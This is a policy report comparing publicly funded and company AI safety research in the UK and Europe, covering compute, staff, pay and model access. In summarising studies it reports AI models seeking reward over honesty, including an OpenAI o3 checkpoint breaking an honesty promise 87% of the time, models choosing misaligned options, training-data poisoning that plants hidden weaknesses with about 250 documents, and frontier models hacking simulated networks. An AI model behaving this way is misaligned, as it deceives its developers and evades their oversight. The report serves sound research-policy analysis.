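# Public Research Capacity for AI Safety in the UK and Europe, Compared with Company Research

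## What public AI safety research is and who does it

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause serious harm and how to detect and prevent it. It covers misuse, such as a criminal using a model to break into a computer network, and models that act against their developers' intentions. AI companies do much of this research on their own products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time, and each employs its own safety researchers.

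Governments in Europe also pay for such research. The UK has a state body for it, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The European Union funds supercomputers and research programmes, including RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), which pools resources for researchers who develop or use AI. How much publicly funded researchers can find out without the companies' help depends on the research question, because safety experiments differ widely in what they need.

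### What the experiments need

Outside researchers can study some questions using only open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used one such model, gpt-oss-120b, to study "reward-seeking", and this part of the work needed no company's permission. During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers. A reward-seeking model does whatever it believes the grader will score highly, even where its users or developers want something else. As long as the grader rewards good behaviour, watching such a model does not distinguish it from a well-behaved one. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training two copies on invented documents that described opposite grader preferences, then measured how far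 the copies' behaviour diverged. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for a version that had learned to cheat on tests.

Open-weight models trail the frontier. When AISI compared hacking ability, the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A delay of half a year hardly matters for some safety questions, but it is a serious drawback for anyone studying what the newest model can do.

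Answering that requires access to the newest model, ideally before its public release. When an outside body tests a model before release, researchers call it pre-deployment testing. In May 2026 AISI published results for a version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was holding back from general release. The institute had it attack two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for practising attacks. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the model solved the first range in six of ten attempts and the second, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

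Testers may need a version of a model that is not on sale, even when the model itself is. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for its hardest range so far. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI (2026) has explained that it sometimes lowers safeguards for outside evaluators, but not for ordinary users, so that the evaluators can measure a model's underlying ability. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, though a setup error had given the model a head start. A student could afford that much computing but could not get a frontier model with its safeguards disabled.

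The costs are quite different when the question is about training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether a model behaves worse because it was trained on so many stories about AI behaving badly. Testing this requires varying the training text, which can't be done with a finished model. The team therefore compared 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. They gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two options, one in line with its developers' wishes and one against them.

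The baseline model chose the bad option 45% of the time on the main set of questions. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text cut this to 31%. Adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well, roughly 1% of the text, lowered it to 9%, while the same quantity of documents about misbehaving AI raised it to 51%. The team wrote the documents around the same scenarios as these questions, but the well-behaved examples also cut the rate from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions for which it had written no documents. This suggests that the models had not just been taught the answers.

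Each training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). The team could not afford to repeat runs to see how much the results varied by chance, and it describes its models as "well behind the frontier". Nobody yet knows whether the effect is as large in a model hundreds of times bigger, and only an organisation that trains such models can find out directly.

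### How frontier research moved to companies

Universities produced much of the early work behind today's language models. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) say that research later shifted towards companies because they could buy or gather far more data, skilled people and compute (the processing power for training and running models). In 2021 the US federal government set aside $1.5 billion for academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Chesterman and Loy note that important research also took place outside universities in the past. Bell Labs, which belonged to the telephone company AT&T, contributed to at least nine Nobel Prizes. But it usually worked with academic partners and drew on publicly funded basic science, whereas AI companies increasingly build on data and compute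 that universities cannot get on similar terms.

The usual measure of the shift is the share of "notable" AI models that come from industry, which was 90% for 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at 91.6% for 2025. Companies alone produced 87 of that year's 95 notable models, companies and universities together produced five, and universities alone produced one. The UK and France had one notable model each, compared with 50 for the United States and 30 for China. Counting all notable models since 2014, Oxford is the only European university among the twenty most productive organisations. It produced 17, while Google, including London-based DeepMind, produced 191.

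These counts come from the research group Epoch AI, whose staff pick models by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for being widely cited, so the list does not cover every model. Counting models also gives little direct evidence of who does safety research. The counts do show who holds the models that safety researchers want to study, and how little of them outsiders can see, since the developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models.

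Chesterman and Loy conclude that universities should stop competing at the frontier and concentrate on judging and checking. The advice is sensible where checking costs much less than building, as in a $50 cyber test. It fits the training experiments less well, because researchers must build models to check anything.

### Who does the research, and who pays

A company funds its own safety team and decides what the team studies, while a state institute gets its funding and remit from government. AISI, for example, is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its task is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and its researchers design their experiments within that task.

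University groups have more freedom to choose their questions, but they depend on a mix of university money, public grants and private donations, and each funder has its own interests. The donations can be large. *Grantmaking*, by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a programme for academics and independent researchers funded by a $12 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

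Publicly funded programmes mostly support other people's research. Taxpayers provide all or most of the resources, officials choose the themes and applicants propose the questions. AISI's Alignment Project, which has both public and private backers, gave grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025 and can also provide cloud computing. The AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's pool of publicly funded computing for AI researchers, allocates time on machines such as Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Projects are chosen for their merit, impact and fit with national priorities, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*.

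Nonprofit evaluators and research groups depend mainly on donors. They choose their own research questions, within the limits of what donors will fund and what companies will let them examine. Some of the sums exceed the Alignment Project's range. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists mainly foundations as the source of FAR.AI's commitments for 2025, and Epoch AI's *Funders* records a single gift of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

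These bodies often work together on one study. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, used Isambard-AI to learn how many malicious documents it takes to plant a hidden weakness in a model during training. About 250 were enough, almost regardless of the model's size, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Because a company worked with a state institute and a national research institute on a publicly funded machine, it is not obvious whether to call this public or company research, and sorting studies by the names on the first page will not settle it.

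### Four inputs

In this report, public research capacity means the compute, people, model access and money that publicly funded bodies can direct to research. Money can rent chips and pay salaries, but the reward-seeking study shows one limit on what it can buy.

Besides the open-weight model, Højmark and colleagues examined copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training, before any safety training. They gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time when the invented documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described a grader that rewards honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's behaviour apparently came to depend more on what the grader rewards as training went on, which is worrying because the whole industry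 relies on this training method.

OpenAI alone holds those saved copies. A ministry could not run the experiment even if it doubled its budget or bought ten thousand more chips. It could train and examine its own model, but the findings would then be about a model the public does not use. The study's outside researchers, from the evaluation group Apollo Research, got access to the copies by co-authoring the study with OpenAI staff. AISI is part of government and has more than 100 technical staff, yet OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly going to withhold new models from it in September 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

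Compute is also of limited use without people. One AIRR call, which Startup Networks reposted, offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI for projects in fields such as fusion and medical research, but stated that "No funding is provided." On paper, the smallest award would cover two of the training runs in *Alignment Pretraining*, but it would not pay anyone to design them, write the code or analyse the results.

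### A hard case for the word "public"

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests whether AI agents could escape their developers' control. It publishes its findings for governments, the public and AI companies. Donations fund most of its work. AISI is among its supporters, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, on assessing loss-of-control risks. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, but it accepts access to the companies' models and large numbers of free tokens, the units companies use to measure and charge for model use.

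This could reasonably be called public research. METR has no shareholders, two governments or their agencies help fund it, and anyone can read its results. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has also stressed that it has not accepted payment from frontier companies for running evaluations. But METR is not a public body. No government can direct its research beyond the work that government has contracted for, and most of its money is private. The distinction between accepting company money and accepting company tokens also seems less important when compute and access are counted as research inputs. If the companies stopped supplying tokens, METR would have to buy them or run fewer tests, and if they withdrew access to unreleased models, it could not buy that access elsewhere.

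Geodesic Research, the Cambridge nonprofit that led *Alignment Pretraining*, is in nearly the opposite position to METR. It describes itself as one of the few nonprofits with both the engineering experience and the compute for such experiments, and most of that compute has come from the state. In a funding application on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, Geodesic said that over the previous twelve months AISI had provided computing time worth about $500,000 and an earlier project grant of $124,660, and Open Philanthropy had given $210,000. About three quarters of the total was therefore public, although Geodesic, like METR, is not part of government. Its training experiments count as part of the UK's public research capacity. METR's work counts as public only where AISI or the European AI Office pays for it, and even then it may depend on models that a company has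 agreed to share.

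## Computing power: what public researchers have and what safety research needs

Geodesic Research trained its models on Isambard-AI, the largest machine in the AI Research Resource. How much more of this work public researchers could do depends on how many GPU-hours the public machines provide, how many of those hours go to safety projects, and how many each experiment needs. The UK government has published details of the size of its machines but much less about how much of their time goes to safety research.

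### The UK's machines and the plan to expand them

Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The machine cost £225 million and began operating in July 2025. Dawn, the AIRR's original machine in Cambridge, is much smaller, with 1,024 Intel chips. The AI minister told Parliament that neither machine's chip count had changed by April 2026 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

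By then the government had promised £36 million to raise computing capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring 2026, as the press release *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* announced. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) provided £16 million and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, provided £20 million, according to Varsity's *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer*. The upgrade included a new system, Zenith, which uses AMD chips. Researchers can now apply for time on it, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*.

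The government's wider plan, DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (July 2025), commits up to £2 billion by 2030, including more than £1 billion to expand the AIRR from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops" (an exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second). The government has set aside up to £250 million to rent part of this expansion as cloud computing, which suits researchers who want to run finished models or need many chips for a short time. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2026) still described this money as "earmarked".

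Another £750 million or so is for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh that will handle both scientific simulation and AI. The roadmap gave 2027 as the date it would come online. In autumn 2026, EPCC, the Edinburgh centre that will run it, was still choosing a supplier and expected to open the service in early 2028 (EPCC, 2026).

DSIT also forecast that demand for compute at the frontier would grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. If that forecast is right and the AIRR expands twentyfold, the AIRR will be 500 times smaller relative to frontier needs than it was at the start. Even if the forecast is far too high, the AIRR will still shrink relative to those needs if they grow more than twentyfold.

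### Europe's machines

EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers, has bought twelve so far. The most powerful is JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany. EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers* lists its peak performance as 1.23 exaflops and its sustained performance as 1 exaflop. Peak performance is the speed the chips could reach if they never had to wait for data or for each other.

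JUPITER is about five times as powerful as Isambard-AI when both are measured on high-precision arithmetic, which scientific simulations need. On that measure, the University of Bristol gives Isambard-AI about 200 petaflops, or 0.2 exaflops. Isambard-AI's figure of 21 exaflops is about twenty times JUPITER's because it counts the faster, low-precision arithmetic that AI models can use, while JUPITER's figure counts high-precision arithmetic.

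World rankings also use the high-precision measure. JUPITER ranked fifth in November 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026), and a second European machine of its class, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a year, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th (Salmon, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, 2026). The rankings are a poor guide to the companies' computing power, because companies do not have to enter their machines and often don't.

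British researchers can use some of this European capacity because the UK belongs to EuroHPC. DSIT says they also have access to EuroHPC's AI Factories. These offer supercomputer time and technical help, mainly to start-ups and smaller companies but also to researchers, and have their own calls for applications.

The AI Gigafactories are a later and much larger plan. When the European Commission announced them in February 2025, it wanted about 100,000 advanced chips at each site, with private investors sharing the cost. The calls for Gigafactories are for groups that would build and run the sites. Safety researchers can apply for computing time only once a site is running and its operators have decided how much to set aside for public research.

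### How the companies compare

By 2025, xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had already passed the planned size of a Gigafactory. It held about 200,000 Nvidia chips that year, about 37 times as many as Isambard-AI. The two systems use different chips, but the differences are small compared with the gap in numbers.

DSIT reported that hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, had together committed more than $300 billion to computing infrastructure in 2025. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, about $300 million at the time, so the hyperscalers' commitment would have paid for roughly a thousand Isambard-AIs. The UK's £2 billion, spread over about five years, is in total less than 1% of what the hyperscalers committed for that one year.

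This comparison overstates the gap because the hyperscalers' money also pays for land, buildings and power, and most of the resulting capacity serves customers. The companies do not have the equivalent of a thousand Isambard-AIs for research, let alone for safety research. But they can move some of their chips to a safety experiment when they think it is worth doing, while a public researcher has to wait for a call for applications to open. Academics call the gap the "compute divide", and narrowing it is one aim of the proposals for a central European institute.

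### From chips to hours

GPU-hours are a better guide than exaflops to how many experiments a machine can support. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could supply at most 47.7 million GPU-hours a year. The real total is lower, because operators stop machines for maintenance and some chips sit idle between jobs.

In June 2026, the UK government's venture fund for AI companies reported that start-ups had submitted over 200 applications in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU-hours in total (Sovereign AI, *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups*, 2026). Granting them all would have taken the whole of Isambard-AI for about seventeen months. The total probably exaggerates what the start-ups need, because applicants for a free resource have good reason to ask for plenty. The fund nevertheless responded by doubling the compute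 available to the start-ups it supports.

Estimates of total demand are much less certain. Salmon describes work for the government in which the consultancy Technopolis put current demand at 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year and expected 1.1 trillion by 2031. Technopolis also estimated that national programmes meet about 15% of the UK's demand for advanced computing. That can't mean 15% of the 33 billion hours, which would be about 5 billion, a hundred times what Isambard-AI can produce in a year. The 15% figure may reflect the consultants' survey, which probably reached too many people who already used the national machines.

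Accounts also differ on whether the AIRR is already full. London Economics, another consultancy, evaluated its early phase and found that capacity had been sufficient. The University of Bristol, which runs Isambard-AI, says that every call for time on the machine has been oversubscribed. These findings can both be true if demand rose quickly after the period London Economics studied. The consultancy itself warned that demand indicators were "starting to already appear constrained by system capacity", largely because of the allocations to start-ups.

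### Who gets the hours

AISI does not have to compete for time on the AIRR, because DSIT guaranteed dedicated access in the roadmap for AISI and for the Sovereign AI Unit, the part of government behind the start-up fund. AISI decides how to use its share, for example to evaluate models or to attack them in search of weaknesses. DSIT did not say how many hours this includes, so outsiders can't tell whether AISI's share is 1% of the AIRR or 20%.

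Other safety researchers have to use the general routes. The table shows what these offered in 2026 and how many training runs each award would cover, assuming 20,000 GPU-hours per run, which is roughly what one run took in *Alignment Pretraining*.

| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours per project | Time limit | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Half of one |
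| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organisations developing products | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | 1 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Teams from universities, companies and other UK organisations | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 2 to 7 |
| AI for Science | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months | 10 to 50 |
| AI Open Access | UK researchers and AI developers, including in the public sector | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 2 to 70 |
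| Sovereign AI | Companies that the fund supports | Up to 1 million | Not stated | 50 |

The largest awards are big enough for serious training research, but safety is not among their stated priorities. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, the AI Open Access call, lists engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine, quantum technology and "AI for scientific discovery". A safety team could apply under the last, which covers new algorithms and software tools. Reviewers score applications partly on fit with the priorities, so the team would have to persuade them that a study of, say, deceptive models belongs under that heading.

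The reviewers are other applicants. Each reads up to five proposals, and UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers and chooses between strong ones partly at random. This is quick and stops a small committee from favouring its own field, but a safety proposal may be judged by people who work on fusion or proteins. A university project needs a leader at lecturer level or equivalent, so doctoral students cannot lead one. The government can also pause anyone's access when it has an urgent national need for the machine.

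No one has published the total number of computing hours that go to safety research. The University of Bristol gives hours for some of its projects, such as 180,000 for a study of human movement and more than half a million for language models in Welsh and other British languages. It also describes two safety projects, Geodesic's study and AISI's study of poisoned training data, but doesn't give hours for either.

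Geodesic's project is one of the better-known safety projects on Isambard-AI, but by a rough estimate it has used a very small part of the machine's capacity. Training on four versions of the text, at 20,000 GPU-hours each, comes to 80,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.2% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. Geodesic received $500,000 of computing time from AISI, which at $2 an hour would be 250,000 GPU-hours, or about 0.5% of a year's supply.

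### Small experiments and large ones

Work on open-weight models needs the least computing. The model in the reward-seeking study, gpt-oss-120b, has about 120 billion parameters, which take up 240 gigabytes at two bytes each. Isambard-AI has 1,362 nodes, each with four chips and around 864 gigabytes of memory, so a single node can hold the model. Running one node continuously for three months takes about 8,700 GPU-hours, which is within the smallest AIRR award. Retraining such a model takes more memory and chips, but a short run is still a modest job for a national supercomputer.

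Training from scratch takes more computing power, but the UK could easily do more of it at Geodesic's scale than it does now. Training each of Geodesic's four versions five times, to see how much the results vary by chance, would take 400,000 GPU-hours. That is less than 1% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity and well within the limit for a single AI Open Access award. At this scale, the obstacles are how the hours are allocated and whether anyone has the staff to use them.

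Larger models are harder to train because the computing an ordinary language model needs grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. Developers usually increase both together, so a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computing. Scaling up from Geodesic's 6.9 billion parameters and 20,000 GPU-hours, one run at 69 billion parameters would take about 2 million GPU-hours, or 4% of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity. A run at 690 billion would take about 200 million GPU-hours, or all of Isambard-AI's capacity for more than four years.

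These figures are rough. Better chips and more efficient designs would lower them, and a team could use much less computing power by training on less text or by changing only the last part of the training. According to the University of Bristol, the start-up Prima Mente has trained a 100-billion-parameter medical model on Isambard-AI with an award of one million GPU-hours, well below what this rule would predict. Public researchers in the UK could therefore probably check whether Geodesic's result holds in a model ten times as large. They could not repeat the whole experiment at a hundred times the size, where one run would occupy the entire AIRR for about eleven weeks even with 420 exaflops.

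### Whether cheap tests are good enough

Much safety research does not involve training large models, so some argue that public researchers don't need much computing power. They can study open-weight models on a few chips. They can also pay for tokens to test the newest models on the company's hardware, as in the $50 run through AISI's cyber range. On this view, a government that wants more safety research should pay for people before it buys chips.

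In most tests, researchers limit how many tokens a model may use on each task, which keeps costs down and makes models easier to compare. Until recently the limit made little difference, because models that had not solved a task early tended to get stuck. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

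AISI extended the work in July 2026. Its *More compute, more capability* reports how results changed as researchers raised the token budget step by step on tasks from cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare. The technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), covers up to twelve models on seven benchmarks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the software tasks by about 25%. On one of AISI's simulated company networks, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

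Longer tasks take more tokens. AISI compared 78 of its own cyber tasks with 211 software tasks from METR and found that the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, although with a lot of variation. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for judging whether a model is dangerous.

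AISI's headline measure is a model's "80% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes four times out of five. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon in cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. If a government required extra safeguards for models that could complete tasks that take a hacker a full day, testing with only the smaller budget would wrongly exempt these models.

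Testing with a small token budget can also make progress look slower than it is. With 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. If 4.7 months were the right baseline for those models, the doubling time would be closer to three months. Newer models make better use of a large token budget than older ones do, so a tester who keeps the budget fixed underestimates each generation by more than the last.

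Larger token budgets don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. More tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code it has written. AISI also noted that its earlier study included too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and that METR had found signs that gains may not continue for every kind of software task. The case against small budgets is strong for hacking but much weaker for tasks where a model gets no feedback.

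Even hacking tests are fairly cheap. In the study with Irregular, an attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Ten attempts at each of 78 tasks would cost about $7,800 at the average price and less than $47,000 at the highest. A university group could pay for that with an ordinary research grant. The finding therefore does not overturn the argument that safety testing needs little computing, at least at the task lengths AISI has mostly tested so far, but it does mean that a test with a very small budget can give a falsely reassuring answer.

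The costs will be harder to meet as the tasks get longer. AISI estimates that a model needs millions of tokens to do an hour of human work and billions to do a week's. At the highest price AISI paid, about $1.20 per million tokens, a two-billion-token attempt would cost $2,400. Ten attempts at each of 78 such tasks would cost nearly $1.9 million per model, and companies release new models every few months.

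If the longest task a model can manage doubles every 4.7 months and the tokens needed grow in proportion, testers need almost six times as many tokens each year to keep up. Testing then stays affordable only if the price of a token falls about as quickly or newer models need fewer tokens. AISI expects the cost per token to keep falling and has found that newer models solve some tasks more efficiently. It is also trying to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones, which would help smaller groups even more than it would help AISI.

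More public supercomputers would do little to lower the cost of testing closed models. Isambard-AI can run open-weight models, but it cannot run closed ones because companies keep their parameters private. To test those models, public researchers need money for tokens or a company willing to supply them for free.

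## People: why researchers move to companies and what brings some back

Money for tokens and chips only helps if someone can design the experiments, and most people with the right training work for companies. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) found that 68% of AI researchers in the United States worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. Talent concentration means a few employers employ a large share of the people who can do a certain kind of work.

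Researchers measure moves to companies by counting where new PhDs take their first jobs, following established researchers from job to job, or looking at where the most cited authors work. These methods give different answers, and most of the good data come from North America. None of the main studies separates safety research from the rest of AI, so applying their findings to safety takes some guesswork.

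### Where new PhDs go

Many accounts of the "brain drain" say that about 70% of new AI PhDs go into industry. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) repeats the figure without giving a country or year. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) dates it to 2023. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) gives an earlier version, almost 70% in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

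The figure covers the United States and Canada and comes from the Taulbee Survey, the Computing Research Association's annual survey of university computing departments about their students and staff. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) used the survey to give 70.7% for 2022, though only 182 of the 297 departments had responded. The table uses counts from Stanford HAI's 2026 report to show how many new AI PhDs entered each sector.

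| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

The industry share for 2022 is 77% in the table but 70.7% in the older report because the older report's total also includes graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or doing something else. The share for 2024 was 63% with those graduates included. "About 70%" is roughly right for 2020, 2022 or 2023, depending on which graduates are included, but it is out of date and does not cover the UK or Europe.

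Companies hired about as many new PhDs in 2024 as in 2022, while the number going into academia nearly doubled. Stanford HAI takes this as a challenge to the idea of a brain drain. But the survey covers only first jobs, so a graduate who takes a short university post and joins a company two years later still counts as academic. In the Computing Research Association's latest figures, industry remained the top destination for new computing PhDs of all kinds, and its share had grown.

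Hardly any of these graduates go into government. Nine did in 2024, up from three in 2022.

### How often established researchers move

The usual way to track established researchers' careers is by the employer listed on each of their papers. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) did this in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* with 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020. Of the 60,701 people whose careers they could trace, 89% had worked only in academia, 3% had worked only in industry, and 8% (nearly 5,000) had moved into industry.

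This method misses anyone who stops publishing, and many people stop when they join a company. Akcigit and colleagues found that industry employed 68% of American AI researchers but accounted for only 32% of AI papers. An academic who joined a company and never published again would be counted as a lifelong academic, so the 8% is probably too low.

The successor study, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025), used OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, and found that young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions were the most likely to leave, often for the largest technology companies. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, on the blog Schneier on Security, gives a figure, based on nearly seven million papers, that appears to come from this study. Highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more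 likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. That ratio doesn't show how many people moved, since a rate 100 times as high could still be modest if the veterans almost never leave.

Akcigit and colleagues avoided the publishing problem by matching published researchers to US Census Bureau payroll records, which cover people whether or not they keep publishing. Their sample includes 42,000 AI researchers. The share leaving academia each year rose from 2.2% in about 2010 to 3.4% in the early 2020s. If nobody came back, a university system would lose about 20% of its researchers in ten years at the lower rate and 29% at the higher one. In 2021, 6.6% of researchers under 40 left, nearly twice the overall rate. About 70% of leavers were still in industry five years later.

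"Industry" in these data means any employer other than a university, college or similar school. A researcher who left a university for a hospital, or for a nonprofit such as METR, would count as having moved to industry. Some of the apparent loss to companies is therefore a loss to other kinds of employer, although the largest group of younger leavers went into professional and technical services, the category that includes much of the technology sector.

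Professors rarely leave for companies. In the North American computing departments that answered the 2022 survey, 66 of more than 8,700 faculty members (less than 1%) took non-academic jobs. The survey covers all of computing, so the rate for AI may be higher. Still, a university trying to keep its AI researchers should probably worry most about its doctoral students and junior staff.

### Where the most cited authors work

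Evidence on the most cited authors is less direct, because studies tend to sort papers by the type of team that wrote them. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, compared papers by university teams, company teams and mixed teams. Company teams were more likely to produce highly cited papers and the best-performing models. University teams wrote most of the papers, and their papers more often combined ideas in unusual ways.

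Company papers may do well partly because companies hire researchers who were already doing well. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed 150,000 computer scientists and found that publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to an academic job. A country could therefore keep most of its AI researchers but lose many whose work attracts the most attention. Citations are an imperfect guide to who would be good at safety research, but they are one of the few signals available to recruiters in every sector.

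### What the jobs pay

Most technical salary offers at the AI Security Institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest* for researchers who work on controlling AI agents. Each salary combines civil service base pay with a technical allowance. At the lowest level, the base is £39,850 and the allowance adds at least £25,150. At the highest, the base is £74,605 and the allowance nearly doubles it. The employer also contributes 28.97% of base pay to a pension, which is about £21,600 at the highest level.

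AISI's top salary is about $193,000 at the exchange rate used earlier for Isambard-AI. In 2022, the median American computer science professor earned about $182,000 for nine months' work, and the median assistant professor earned $119,000. British universities generally pay less than American ones, so AISI can compete with universities for most researchers.

Competing with companies for researchers is harder, particularly at the top of the pay scale. Between 2011 and 2021, men doing AI research in American industry earned an average of $158,000 a year and men in academia earned $93,000, in 2015 dollars. For women, the averages were $113,000 and $77,000. Earnings for the top 1% reached $1.94 million in industry in 2021, compared with $392,000 in academia. Twenty years earlier, the top industry figure was only twice the academic one.

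These figures are a rough guide to the pay a London researcher gives up by joining AISI. The averages cover every kind of employer outside academia, from hospitals to software firms, so frontier companies probably pay well above them. The data also exclude unexercised share options and end before the bidding for AI staff that followed ChatGPT's release. AISI's pay is respectable compared with ordinary industry research, but civil service allowances will not match an offer of a million pounds.

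### What attracts researchers besides pay

Pay and access to computing power both affect where researchers work. If only pay mattered, AISI would have trouble hiring anyone a frontier company wanted. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that industry's AI models were on average 29 times as big as academic ones in 2021, so a researcher who wanted to study large models had a good reason to join a company even at the same salary.

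The timing of the moves fits this explanation. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which improves steadily with more data and computing. Afterwards, the yearly rate at which academics under 40 moved to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for other firms stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues argue that the big firms had the data and machines to exploit the new design. But those firms could also afford higher salaries, and the figures can't separate the effect of pay from that of data and machines.

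Geoffrey Irving's career shows how model access can influence someone who is already well paid. He led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the government, as he explains in *Why I joined AISI*. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because most of the work he wanted to do needed a company's scale and access to its models. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he calls this "a bad take". He now thinks independent researchers can do far more than he had realised, but he still believes it is easiest to do some work inside a company, such as full-scale reinforcement learning or studies that need full access to the internals of the newest models.

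Researchers also leave one rich company for another. Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent*, using figures from the data firm Zeki, says DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one it lost in mid-2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Over the past year, 60% of the researchers who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Former employees attribute the departures partly to Google's growing focus on its commercial Gemini models, which some feel has pushed aside open-ended, long-term science. Better offers may also have contributed, but the complaint suggests a public body could attract some of these people by giving them more freedom.

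AISI advertises that freedom, offering recruits "research bets without product pressure", opportunities to publish, plenty of computing power and access to several frontier models before release. Early access depends on the companies. If they withheld new models, AISI would find it harder to recruit researchers as well as to test the models.

### How AISI hires outside the ordinary rules

British law normally requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after fair and open competition, as the Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018) explain. The Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this rule and can allow exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them.

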